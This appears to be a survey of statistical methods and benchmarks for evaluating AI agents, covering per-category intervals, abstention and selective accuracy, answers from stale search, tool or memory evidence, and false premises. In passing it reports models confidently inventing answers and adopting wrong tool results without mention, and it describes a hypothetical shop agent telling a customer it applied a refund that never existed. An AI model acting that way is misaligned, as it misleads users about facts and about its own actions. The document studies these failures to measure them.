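The more familiar formula, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small samples. If an agent passes all 40 tasks in a category, this formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as though the agent could never fail, while the Wilson interval runs from 91% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the familiar formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred tasks. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares several methods on simulated and real evaluation data and recommends Wilson's for pass-or-fail scores.

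An evaluator would need more than 300 tasks in that category to measure a 30% pass rate to within five points either way. Running the same 40 tasks ten times each instead would give a better estimate of the agent's pass rate on those tasks, but no information about other tasks of the same kind.

### Comparing two models within a category

When two models attempt the same tasks, an evaluator can compare them task by task, which removes the noise from differences in task difficulty. McNemar's test uses only the tasks that exactly one model passed. If the models were equally good, these tasks would split about evenly between them.

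Suppose one model passes 30 of 40 tasks and another passes 24. If the weaker model passed nothing that the stronger one failed, they differ on six tasks, all in the stronger model's favour. Equally good models would produce a split that lopsided about 3% of the time. But the same pass rates could come from models that differ on 18 tasks, split 12 to 6, which would happen by chance about 24% of the time. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the pass rates alone, so benchmarks should publish results for each task.

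Counts this small need an exact calculation rather than an approximation. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, calculates exactly when there are fewer than 25 disagreements. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) also uses the exact calculation, because some of its categories have as few as 47 pairs of answers.

A paired test on all 400 benchmark tasks cannot detect a difference between models A and B. They passed the same number of tasks, so the number that only A passed must equal the number that only B passed. The same test can detect a difference on the 40 false-premise tasks. For example, both models might pass 10 of these tasks, A alone another 2, and B alone another 20. If the models were equally good at these tasks, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 2 to 20 would be about 1 in 8,000.

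In SafeActBench, two harnesses gave different results on many individual cases, but the differences mostly canceled in the total score. Qwen3.8-Flash scored 2.8 points higher in Qwen Code than in Inspect on the cases that use tools, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to +6.8. Of these 570 cases, it succeeded on 75 only in Qwen Code and on 59 only in Inspect, so the results differed on 134. Some of that disagreement is run-to-run variation, but the small difference in total scores doesn't mean that the harness had little effect on individual cases.

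### Many categories, many chances to be wrong

When two models are equally good, a test with a 5% threshold still gives a false alarm in one of every twenty comparisons on average. Across 20 independent categories, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so with four categories it becomes 1.25%. The six-to-nothing split, which has a p-value of 3%, would no longer count as significant, but the 1-in-8,000 result for false premises still would.

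The danger is greater when someone has searched for the failing group, because the search may have checked hundreds of possible groups. The usual protection is to search for the group in one set of tasks and test it on another. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, did this with 80 *τ*-bench tasks, 40 for the search and 40 for confirmation. They kept all runs of a task on the same side of the split and counted each task once, however many times they ran it.

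Adding a planning step and a verification step to an agent based on Qwen3-8B raised its success rate by 3.75 points on the search tasks but did not change it on the confirmation tasks. The paper also looked for types of task on which the advantage weakened, but reported none because the answer changed whenever the tasks were resampled. The paper acknowledges that 40 confirmation tasks are too few to rule out a useful gain, and Qwen3-8B is a small model that Alibaba has since superseded. Even so, a team that had run only the search tasks could have adopted the extra steps because of a gain that did not recur.

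### The mean and the worst category

Evaluators often summarise category scores by their unweighted mean, also called the macro average. This stops a large category from dominating, but equal weighting is still a choice that affects the result. On SafeActBench, the unweighted mean is higher than the overall score for all ten combinations because the easiest category, judging actions without tools, makes up 13% of the cases but has 20% of the weight in the mean.

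How the designer draws the categories also affects the unweighted mean. If the 400-task benchmark split its false-premise tasks into two categories and A passed 30% of each, A's unweighted mean would fall from 53.75% to 49%, even though its results were the same.

Also reporting the worst category's score exposes a weakness that either average could hide. In the example, the worst scores are 30% for A and 75% for B. Among the four SafeActBench combinations above, Claude Opus 5 has the highest worst-category score (60.3%). DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which led all ten combinations on single actions and chains, scores only 49.1% on cases where it should investigate and not act.

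An agent's worst category score is usually too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy scores. If an agent's true pass rate were 75% in each of 20 categories of 40 tasks, its lowest measured score would typically be around 62%. A benchmark with more categories therefore tends to give every agent a lower worst score, so readers need the number of categories and the interval as well as the score. It can also be uncertain which category is the worst. Model A scored 30% on false premises and 50% with failed tools, but with 40 tasks in each category, a gap of that size could still be chance.

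### Selective accuracy by category

Selective accuracy is also a weighted average, but with different weights:

overall selective accuracy = sum over categories of (share of answers in the category × selective accuracy in the category)

An agent can change how much each category counts towards its selective accuracy by abstaining. Suppose it answers 100 easy questions with 90% accuracy and 100 hard ones with 50% accuracy, for 70% overall. If it then abstains at random on 80 of the hard questions, it gives 120 answers, of which 100 are right, and its selective accuracy rises to 83%. Yet it is no better at answering either kind of question, or at recognising its mistakes within either kind.

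*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) checked for this effect in content moderation, where a model decides whether to flag text as harmful. The test combines seven existing benchmarks of about 200 items each. Hu let each model decide only half of the items, leaving the rest to human reviewers, and chose that half in two ways. The pooled method kept the half of the whole test on which the model was most confident. The within-benchmark method kept the most confident half of each benchmark and averaged the results.

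For four of the six general-purpose models, selective risk differed by no more than 1.3 percentage points between the pooled and within-benchmark methods, so their gains from abstaining did not come from dropping the hardest benchmarks entirely. For OLMo-2-7B, however, the risk was 24.7% with the pooled method and 19.3% with the within-benchmark method. The pooled method's single threshold probably kept too many of the model's answers from the benchmarks where it was most overconfident. On one of these, BeaverTails, the model missed 94% of the harmful content.

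A study from October 2026 found a far larger difference between categories. Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-ToM*, tested Jev, a model that picks from a list of possible answers and gives a probability for each. The 11,117 questions came from nine test sets about what people in stories and conversations know, believe or feel. The researchers kept only the answers to which Jev gave a probability of at least 90%:

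| Test set | Error with no abstention | Answers kept | Coverage | Wrong answers kept | Error among kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMATO | 16.4% | 651 | 47% | 12 | 1.8% |
| SimpleToM | 40.9% | 418 | 47% | 146 | 34.9% |
| Hi-ToM | 40.3% | 33 | 21% | 0 | 0% |
| All nine | 25% | 6,376 | 57% | 826 | 13.0% |

ToMATO and SimpleToM have almost the same coverage, but the error rate among the answers kept is nearly twenty times as high on SimpleToM, so the pooled rate of 13.0% describes neither benchmark. Hi-ToM had no errors in 33 answers, but that sample is too small to establish that its error rate is low, since the 95% interval still reaches about 10%.

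SimpleToM mixes two kinds of question. With no abstention, Jev was right on 89% of the questions about what a character knows and on 44% of those about how the character will behave or whether the behaviour is reasonable. An abstention threshold set on the first kind could easily fail on the second. Neither *Jev-ToM* nor *Safety-Flag* tests tool use, so their figures are weak evidence of how much an agent's scores would differ between categories.

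### When abstention widens the gap

Abstention can make answers less reliable in the weakest category. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained models on five image and text datasets that contain misleading shortcuts, such as a lung condition often appearing alongside the device used to treat it. They made the models abstain when confidence was low. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the weakest group often gained little.

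On MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy in the weakest group from 65% to 75%. Accuracy in the second-weakest group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 to 20 points. On CelebA, a set of photographs labelled by hair colour, accuracy in the weakest group fell as the model abstained more.

Accuracy can fall this way because a model that relies on a shortcut may be most confident where the shortcut fails. Abstaining on low-confidence cases then removes right answers and leaves confident mistakes. Jones and colleagues compared each model with a hypothetical one that gave the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them without regard to group. The real models did substantially worse on the weakest group.

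Training models to be about equally accurate in every group before any abstention worked better, and abstaining then helped all the groups. But that training needs group labels, which a developer won't have for a category nobody has noticed. The experiments also used image and text classifiers from 2020 or earlier, and an agent that can look for more evidence might behave differently.

### Coverage and risk in a tool-using agent

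Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, report both measures by category for an agent with about 45 tools that answers questions from a research group's own collection of papers. They ran it with three open-weight models. Each cell gives coverage, then selective risk:

| Questions | Should the agent answer? | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 199 with the source in the collection, web access on | Yes | 93.5%, 7.0% | 92.5%, 5.4% | 62.8%, 10.4% |
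| 50 with the source in the collection, web access off | Yes | 70.0%, 8.6% | 58.0%, 6.9% | 50.0%, 20.0% |
| The same 50 with the source removed, web access off | No | 14.0%, 71.4% | 8.0%, 50.0% | 6.0%, 33.3% |
| 100 about papers that do not exist, web access on | No | 2.0%, none given | 0.0%, none given | 28.0%, none given |

Qwen3.8-27B answered 58% of the questions when the source paper was available and 8% when it was missing. Since the questions were the same, the drop is good evidence that the agent was responding to the missing source. Pooling the middle two rows would hide this difference and give a coverage of 33%, which would make the agent look overcautious.

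The high risks in the third row are weak evidence because they rest on only seven, four and three answers. For Qwen3.8-27B, two of the four answers were wrong, and the 95% interval runs from 15% to 85%. Fischer and colleagues say these samples are too small to interpret. The coverage figures in that row are more informative because they rest on all 50 questions.

In the last row, gpt-oss-20b's 28% coverage is largely an artefact, because in 20 of the 28 runs counted as answers the model stopped without writing a final message. None of the three models made up a citation to a paper in the collection.

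### Categories with no valid answer

The last row has no selective risk because its questions are about papers that do not exist, so no answer to them can be right. An agent that answers any of them has a selective accuracy of zero, whether it answers one or all 100. An agent that correctly abstains on all of them has given no answers, so its selective accuracy is undefined (0/0).

In such a category, evaluators should report the share of questions on which the agent abstained, and leave the category out of any average of selective accuracies. Selective accuracy is undefined for an agent that abstains on every question. Counting it as zero would penalize the agent for abstaining correctly, and omitting it only for that agent would mean that different agents' averages covered different categories.

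Whether this problem arises depends on the answer key. When the source was removed from the collection, each model still got two of the 50 questions right, from other papers or from what it had learned in training, so selective accuracy was still defined. A benchmark of questions with false premises can count correcting the premise as a right answer, and selective accuracy then works as usual.

### When a decision needs one number

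A table of category scores doesn't by itself settle which agent a company should choose, but the company can use it to calculate a single number based on its own mix of requests and its own costs. If only someone else's total is available, the company can't recover the category scores from it.

Hu does this for content moderation. If a share π of posts is harmful and missing a harmful post costs λ times as much as wrongly flagging a harmless one, the average cost per post is

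cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Qwen2.5-32B wrongly flags 18.6% of harmless posts and misses 8.7% of harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B wrongly flags 9.8% and misses 54.1%. If half of all posts are harmful and both errors count equally, Qwen2.5-32B has the lower overall error rate, at 14% against 32%. If only 2% are harmful, OLMo-2-7B's high miss rate matters much less, and its overall error rate is lower, at 11% against 18%. If half of the posts are harmful and a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, Gemma-2-9B narrowly beats them both.

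In an average, a high score in one category can offset a low score in another. When that is unacceptable, the company can set a minimum for each category and rank only the agents that meet it. With a minimum of 50%, model A would be excluded, because even the upper end of its interval for false premises is 45%.

Whichever rule the company uses, it should fix the weights before it sees the results. In *Jev-ToM*, Jev beat GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, by 73.2% to 71.6% when the average included the test sets' own control questions. Without those questions, GPT-3.5 scored higher, with 70.9% to Jev's 69.1%.

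## Answers from stale evidence

An agent can search the web and still give an answer that is months out of date. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) told GPT-5.6 Luna that the date was 8 August 2026, let it use OpenAI's web search and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. The model searched PayPal's website once, received 18 results and opened none of them. It then answered that Chriss was the chief executive and cited an old article on the site.

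This is a stale-evidence answer. It used to be true, and the agent gave it as if it still were. Most graders would mark it wrong just as they would an invented name, although the two mistakes need different fixes. The answer also doesn't show where the old name came from, since the cited article was out of date but the model had probably learned the name in training too.

### Four sources of an old value

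An evaluator can separate the possible causes by changing one of them at a time:

| Source of the old value | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model remembers a former chief executive | Ask the question with no tools |
| A page or search result | The results include last year's article | Supply the current page directly |
| The agent's own memory | A saved note gives the user's old address | Remove the note and ask again |
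| A tool | A stored copy of a database holds last month's prices | Compare the result with the true value then and now |

A grader needs both the current value and the superseded one to recognise a stale answer. In the PayPal case, "Lores" is right, "Chriss" is stale and any other name is a different kind of error. The grader also needs the date of the change, because the model may know the new value without searching if the change came before its training cutoff. The test also needs control facts, which are similar facts that have not changed. Without them, a model that assumed everything had changed would look well informed.

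Walters and colleagues collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff that developers had reported for any of the models tested. The facts cover drug labels (62), company finances (52), sports transfers (47), deaths (43), senior company officers (13) and chemical classifications (8). The controls include athletes who had been at the same club since at least March 2024. With search, every model got at least 97% of the control questions right.

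A correct answer doesn't prove that the agent used current evidence. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna gave 24 correct answers out of 103 to open questions about the changed facts. Some of these facts, such as a company's next quarterly revenue, are partly predictable.

Reference answers can also go stale. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) reviewed the reference answers in three existing question sets. Of the annotation errors they found, 76% arose because the true answer had since changed, and 10% because the source page no longer supported the answer. An agent with up-to-date information loses marks on such questions.

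### Search results that the model did not open

Live search results change from day to day, which makes models hard to compare. Walters and colleagues therefore saved ten results for each of 223 facts and gave every model the same ten. Each result had a title, an address and a snippet (a short extract from the page), and the model could open the page to read more. Every list included a page with the current value. The researchers added one in the 62 cases where the search engine had not ranked such a page in its top ten.

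They tested seven configurations. The accuracy figures are for open questions, such as which club a player plays for, while the last column covers all the kinds of prompt in the study:

| Model | Right / answered | Accuracy | Runs that opened no page |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 165 / 173 | 95.4% | 7.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 201 / 213 | 94.4% | 13.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 159 / 172 | 92.4% | 2.6% |
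| gemma-4-31b | 160 / 174 | 92.0% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 179 / 195 | 91.8% | 9.9% |
| gemma-4-31b, with reasoning | 163 / 182 | 89.6% | 56.5% |
| qwen3-8b | 133 / 155 | 85.8% | 76.0% |

Because these accuracies exclude abstentions, they are selective accuracies. They put gpt-oss-20b first, although GLM-5.3-Flash gave 36 more correct answers.

Walters and colleagues then sorted the runs by how much the model had read. Answers were stale in 6.4% of runs that opened no page (87 of 1,366), 1.7% of runs that opened a page but did not cite it (17 of 990), and 1.3% of runs that cited a page they had opened (8 of 632). The gap was much larger for sports. Among the open-weight models, 20.2% of sports answers were stale when the model opened no page, against 2.1% when it cited an opened one. The snippets are a likely reason, since they included the current club for 72% of the sports facts and the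 old club for 70%.

The models chose when to open pages, so these figures don't prove that opening a page prevents stale answers. The model that opened pages least, qwen3-8b, was also the smallest and least accurate. Sports answers also account for much of the difference. Without the open-weight models' sports answers, the stale rates are about 3.1% when no page was opened and 1.2% when an opened page was cited.

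How often a model opens pages also depends on the harness. GPT-5.6 Luna opened no page in 53.6% of runs with OpenAI's own search, compared with 9.9% when it used the saved results. Some questions were prone to stale answers in both settings. On questions where Luna had given a stale answer with live search, 12.9% of answers in the saved-results test were stale, compared with 5.0% on the other questions.

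### Supplying the current page

A more direct test of reading is to put the right page in front of the model. Walters and colleagues took 50 athletes who had changed clubs and asked three models to check a claim that named the former club. They counted how often each model accepted the claim:

| Evidence | gemma-4-31b | gpt-oss-20b | qwen3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
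| Ten search results | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| Current Wikipedia page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

The causes seem to differ between models. Without evidence, gemma-4-31b accepted half of the old claims, which suggests it was relying on its training. It never opened a page in its 14 failures with search, and supplying the page eliminated the errors. qwen3-8b accepted only one old claim without evidence but 16 with search results, so old information in the results is a more likely cause. Even with the current page, it accepted eight.

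Some failures therefore remain after retrieval has succeeded. To study them, Walters and colleagues gave three open-weight models a fact sheet that named a player's old club, followed by the player's current Wikipedia page. At each layer of the network, they estimated a score for each club as the answer. When a model wrongly answered with the old club, the page had still raised the new club's score, but had lowered the old club's score much less than in successful runs. In qwen3-8b, the new club's score typically overtook the old club's in the upper layers, then fell below it in the last few. These results describe the failure but don't establish its cause.

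Changing the harness to repeat the question after each page the model opened fixed 41 of 157 failed checks. In each check, the model had to find the one outdated line on a fact sheet.

GPT-5.6 Luna is the lightest model in its family, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models. Walters and colleagues also required a fixed answer line, which can change how a model responds. But Hu and colleagues found a similar problem in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With search, these models answered 70.1% and 64.6% of the questions correctly. After each failure, Hu and colleagues reran the model with only the documents that contained the answer. If it succeeded, they ran it again with those documents mixed with the other search results. A model that passes the first rerun and fails the second was distracted by the other documents.

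Distraction was the main cause of failure, ahead of not finding the evidence. Search quality still mattered, since GPT-5.4 performed substantially worse with outside search tools than with OpenAI's own. Both companies have released newer models since.

### Tools that return old data

Company agents often read from stored copies of databases, which may lag behind the originals. *ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) simulates a company's software licences, staff, prices and contracts, and logs every change. An agent based on Nemotron 3 Ultra answered 180 questions from stored copies of this data. The grader used the log to work out the correct answer to each question both when the system last refreshed the data and when the agent answered. An answer that matches only the earlier correct answer counts as a freshness error, and one that matches neither counts as a reasoning error.

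One day after the system made the copies, there were seven freshness errors whether or not it refreshed them on a schedule. After 28 days, there were four freshness errors and 65.0% accuracy with scheduled refreshes, compared with 45 errors and 36.7% accuracy without them. The system gave 51 more wrong answers without scheduled refreshes, and freshness errors account for 41 of these. Some of the other ten may have combined data of different ages, so they were not correct at either time.

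The age of the data was a poor guide to where errors occurred. Contract terms were 29 days old in both 28-day tests and caused no freshness errors because they rarely changed. Prices, which the system refreshed weekly, caused all four errors in the 28-day test with scheduled refreshes.

If a tool result has no date, the agent may be unable to tell that it is old. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested results that do contain a clue to their age. Its software records an agent's run, changes one tool result and runs the agent again with the same task and tools. In one scenario, a user asks for India's current population, and the software replaces a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion with the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. The result still showed the year, but three of the five agents presented the census figure as current.

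The agents passed an average of five out of ten scenarios with stale data, compared with 8.6 out of ten when a tool timed out. For the weakest agent, a Llama model, retrying the call fixed the timeouts, but none of the fixes helped much with stale data. Mazumder and Lia wrote the stale-data scenarios themselves, so the pass rates are weak evidence of how often agents answer from stale data in practice.

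### Old entries in the agent's memory

Some agents save notes about a user and consult them in later conversations. A note can become wrong without anyone correcting it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions cycling to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The user never retracts the first statement, but an assistant should no longer plan a commute by bike.

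Their benchmark has 400 such cases in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of them the new statement concerns the same fact as the old one, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a flat in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact undermines another, as with the broken leg. Three probes test each case in different ways. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the general-purpose models they tested:

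| Probe | Example | Same fact | Related fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| State resolution | Asks whether the user still cycles to work | 92% | 69% |
| Premise resistance | Requests a maintenance plan for a bike the user supposedly rides daily | 30% | 14% |
| Implicit policy adaptation | Requests a commute plan for this week | 71% | 55% |

The model usually recognised an outdated fact when asked about it directly. It was less likely to apply that knowledge when planning, and much less likely when the request assumed the old fact. Its average was 55.2%, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%.

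Retrieving the new statement often wasn't enough to produce a correct answer. LightMem, a memory system built on GPT-4o mini, found the new statement for 77.5% of the direct questions but still answered 56.1% of those wrongly. When new information arrived, LightMem often recalled the old entry that conflicted with it, but marked only 3.3% of those entries for updating. Similarly, in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), tool-using agents retrieved the latest value in 55 difficult runs but acted on it in only 30.

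Chao and colleagues built a prototype that, before saving a new statement, checks which old entries it affects. With GPT-4o mini, the prototype averaged 68.0%, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o mini alone. Most of the gain came from the first two probes. On the planning probe, the prototype scored 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Every case in STALE contains a change, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an agent discards a memory that is still valid. Some of the expected inferences are also debatable. In one case, a user settles in Portland and later finds a bark scorpion in a boot. The agent is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives there, but the user could be travelling.

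Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, include questions about the past and memories that should be kept after an update. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the Sydney entry is wrong for restaurant recommendations but right for a question about where the user used to live. An agent that deleted old entries would fail the questions about the past.

### Separating retrieval from the answer

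The STALE scores combine two steps, finding the right memory and using it. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measures them separately. It uses 892 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as the team a cyclist rides for, and reports results for 468 of them. The dates come from Wikidata, a public database, so which value counts as current doesn't depend on the systems being tested. Each version of a fact enters the memory in order, followed by a question about the latest one.

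Murshed classifies the top search result as current, stale or a miss (a result about a different fact). A standard search by similarity of meaning returned the current version first for 46.4% of questions, a stale version for 53.0% and a miss for 0.6%. The old and new statements both name the cyclist, so they match the question about equally well.

Putting the more recent of the top two results first raised the current share to 92.5%. But when Qwen2.5 14B answered from the top five results, the reordering lowered its accuracy from 55.8% to 32.9%. GLM-4.6's accuracy rose only from 61.1% to 67.7%. The five results usually still included the old version, and the models could not see the dates.

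Murshed isolated this effect with two memory systems that returned the same top result for all 468 questions. One kept old versions and the other overwrote them:

| Memory system | Top result current | Old and new versions both in top five | Qwen2.5 14B accuracy | GLM-4.6 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps old versions | 98.9% | 99.8% | 32.7% | 68.4% |
| Overwrites them | 98.9% | 0% | 98.3% | 97.9% |

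A benchmark that scored only the top result would give the two systems the same score, although they differ by 65.6 points for one model and 29.5 for the other. Without search results, the models got 8.8% and 24.4% right, so they were not simply recalling the answers from training.

Adding the year to each statement nearly eliminated the difference. Qwen2.5 14B then scored 98.3% with both systems, and GLM-4.6 scored 95.7% with one and 97.2% with the other. Dates are therefore a simple alternative to overwriting, if the memory system records them correctly and passes them on. Both models are older and weaker than today's leading ones, which may handle undated contradictions better.

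### Labels and dates that give away the answer

Test data can contain clues that make old evidence easier to recognise than it would be in practice. An earlier benchmark used in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) labelled superseded facts "[OUTDATED]". Removing the label lowered accuracy by 14 points for a baseline that searched and reranked stored facts, and by 18 points for another baseline. Yadav's own product, MemStrata, which retires an old value when a new one arrives, lost only four points.

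Yadav's newer tests use pairs of statements that differ only in the value, such as a timeout of 1,800 seconds and later one of 3,600 seconds. The order of arrival is meant to be the only clue to which value is current, but software versions provide another because the higher number is usually newer. When a standard search system had to answer, it gave the old value for 15% of the software versions and 35% to 40% of the other three kinds of fact. The rates were 5% to 30% when the system could decline to answer, so abstention had hidden many of these errors. Each set has only 20 to 30 questions.

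Dates can provide a similar shortcut. Hu and colleagues found that in two earlier benchmarks nearly all the misleading documents were older than the correct one, so a model could succeed by always choosing the newest. Their test adds newer documents that answer a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the world, and old claims republished under a new date.

A model that relies on dates can be misled by wrong ones. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested four small Qwen3 models with a current record, such as a calendar entry for Room B, and an old note that named Room A. The three larger models ignored the old note in its plain form. But giving the note a later date than the record increased the share of runs that followed the note by 52 to 56 percentage points in the two largest models, and by 15 to 26 points in the two smallest. A difference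 of one day was enough to have this effect. People might well make the same mistake, since the false date made the note look like an update.

Real documents often carry dates and warnings, and an agent should use them. A test without these clues therefore measures a narrower ability than ordinary use requires. Running the same questions with correct, missing and misleading dates would show how much an agent depends on them.

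### When the tool and the model disagree

In most of these tests the agent should trust the newer external evidence. But a tool can also be wrong when the model's own knowledge is right. Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, tested both situations with 542 factual questions. They first asked each model for its best answer without tools, then repeated the question with a tool result that they had made right or wrong. That gives four cases:

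| Model's own answer | Tool result | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Give that answer |
| Right | Wrong | Keep its own answer |
| Wrong | Right | Follow the tool |
| Wrong | Wrong | Point out the conflict and abstain |

A score that records only which source the model followed can't distinguish useful deference from harmful deference. Suppose two models each disagree with a tool on 100 questions, and for each model the tool is right on 50 and the model's own answer is right on the other 50. The first model follows the tool only when the tool is right, and the second only when the tool is wrong. Both follow the tool half the time, but the first answers all 100 questions correctly and the second answers none correctly.

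The main results cover four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. When their own answer was wrong and the tool was right, the models followed the tool in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases. When their own answer was right and the tool was wrong, they kept their answer in 6.5% to 17.1% of cases. When both were wrong, they repeated the tool's answer in 78.4% to 86.0% of cases. None of 120 responses that adopted a wrong tool result mentioned that it disagreed with the model's own answer.

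After further training, the Mistral model kept its correct answers 41.8 percentage points more often when the tool was wrong, but followed the tool 27.6 points less often when it was right. On a test with only wrong tool results, this would have looked like a clear success. If exactly one of the model and the tool is right in each disagreement, the retrained model does better than the original only when the tool is right less than about 60% of the time. The same training improved Gemma on both measures, by 17.0 and 5.6 points, so Gemma did get better at distinguishing correct tool results from wrong ones.

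The wrong tool results in MemToC are plausible substitutes for the right answer, not necessarily outdated values. The models are also small and old, though a single run with Llama 3.3 70B, which kept its correct answer only 21% of the time, suggests that size alone doesn't solve the problem. Rewording the instructions changed how often a model kept its correct answers by 7 to 15 points, enough to change which model scored higher.

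## Accepting false premises

A request can itself contain a false premise, which is a false claim that the request takes for granted. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how many eggs tigers lay. Another example is the STALE benchmark's request for a maintenance plan for a bike that the user no longer rides.

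The measures can give different results when a request rests on a false premise, because an agent can follow the instruction and still do the wrong thing. Suppose a customer tells a shop's agent, "Put last week's $72 refund towards my new order", but the shop never issued a refund. An agent that takes $72 off the order has followed the instruction. The agent should instead say that there was no refund, which leaves the instruction unfulfilled. A grader that checks only the database would catch the deduction, but it would also pass an agent that left the order unchanged and told the customer it had applied the refund.

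According to *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026), models are less likely to correct false premises when asked to do routine work. One of its 300 test requests is for the advantages of "Gemini 4.5 over GPT-6.5", two models that did not exist. A comparison table would meet this request even though every entry would be invented. Premises like this need regular checks because a company may later release a product with that name.

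### Scoring a correction

If a model is asked how many eggs a tiger lays and replies "None, because tigers give birth to cubs", it both answers the question and rejects its premise, so benchmark designers have to decide how to count the reply. Suppose an agent is given 100 sound questions and 100 with false premises. It answers all the sound questions, 80 of them correctly. It corrects 50 of the false premises, accepts 40, and declines to answer the other 10 without saying why.

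| | Corrections count as right answers | Corrections count as abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 190 | 140 |
| Right answers | 130 | 80 |
| Coverage | 95% | 70% |
| Selective accuracy | 68% | 57% |
| Overall accuracy | 65% | 40% |

The agent's replies are the same in both columns. Under the second rule, false-premise questions have no valid answer, so the figure to report is the abstention rate, which is 60% here. However, that rate counts the 10 unexplained refusals the same as the 50 corrections, although users learn what was wrong only from a correction.

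Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, count corrections as abstentions. If a user asks whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds, their grader gives the same credit for "Leopards don't have wings" and for a bare refusal. It also accepts an answer that expresses enough uncertainty. *AgentCollabBench* (2026), which tests agents that work together, instead asks whether a reply treats the false claim as true. The two rules would probably grade replies about tiger eggs as follows:

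| Reply | AbstentionBench | AgentCollabBench |
|---|---|---|
| "None. Tigers give birth to cubs." | Abstained | Did not adopt the claim |
| "I can't help with that." | Abstained | Did not adopt the claim |
| "Perhaps two or three, but I'm not sure." | Abstained | Adopted the claim |
| "Two or three." | Did not abstain | Adopted the claim |

They disagree about the third reply, which hedges about the number but not the premise. A user who read it could still believe that tigers lay eggs.

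*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small on-device model on 110 questions with false premises. The model abstained on 30.9% and confidently made up an answer on 69.1%. These shares add up to 100%, so any hedged reply must have been counted in one group or the other. Separate counts of corrections, unexplained refusals, hedged answers and confident answers would let readers apply their own scoring rules. For an agent, evaluators also need to record whether it acted on the false premise.

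### AbstentionBench and reasoning models

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets, which contain more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. These questions fall into six scenarios: false premises, unknown answers, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. The datasets also include answerable questions, to detect models that abstain too often. The researchers tested 20 models without tools and measured abstention recall, the share of should-abstain questions on which a model abstained.

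Questions with false premises were among the harder of the six scenarios. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 53% of them, its lowest rate in any scenario, compared with 79% of questions with unknown answers. Overall, larger Llama models abstained about as often as smaller ones.

The best-known finding concerns reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the models they were built from. These averages cover all the scenarios:

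| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B, its reasoning version | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, its reasoning version | 81% | 46% |

Both reasoning versions were more accurate but abstained less, by an average of 24 percentage points. A benchmark of answerable questions would have shown only the gain in accuracy. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct answers during training biases models towards confident replies.

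Two pairs of models are limited evidence about reasoning in general, and the result may not hold for false premises in particular. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had about the same overall recall as Llama 3.3 70B and did better than GPT-4o on two of the four false-premise datasets. The grader also missed 17% of the real abstentions in a human-labelled sample. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba have since released newer models.

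### When the agent can search

Xie and colleagues tested whether searching helps models catch false premises. They ran nine models with and without a search tool, allowing up to ten Wikipedia searches per question. They paired questions that have no valid answer with similar ones that do. For example, they paired the tiger-egg question with one about how many cubs a tiger gives birth to.

In the false-premise category, search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 50.8% to 65.3% but lowered abstention on the unanswerable ones from 69.6% to 60.7%. More than half of that drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate fell from 83.4% to 33.7%. For most models, search did little harm on false premises. Without Hermes3-3B, average abstention falls only from 67.8% to 64.1%, and two of the larger models, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking, abstained slightly more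 often with search.

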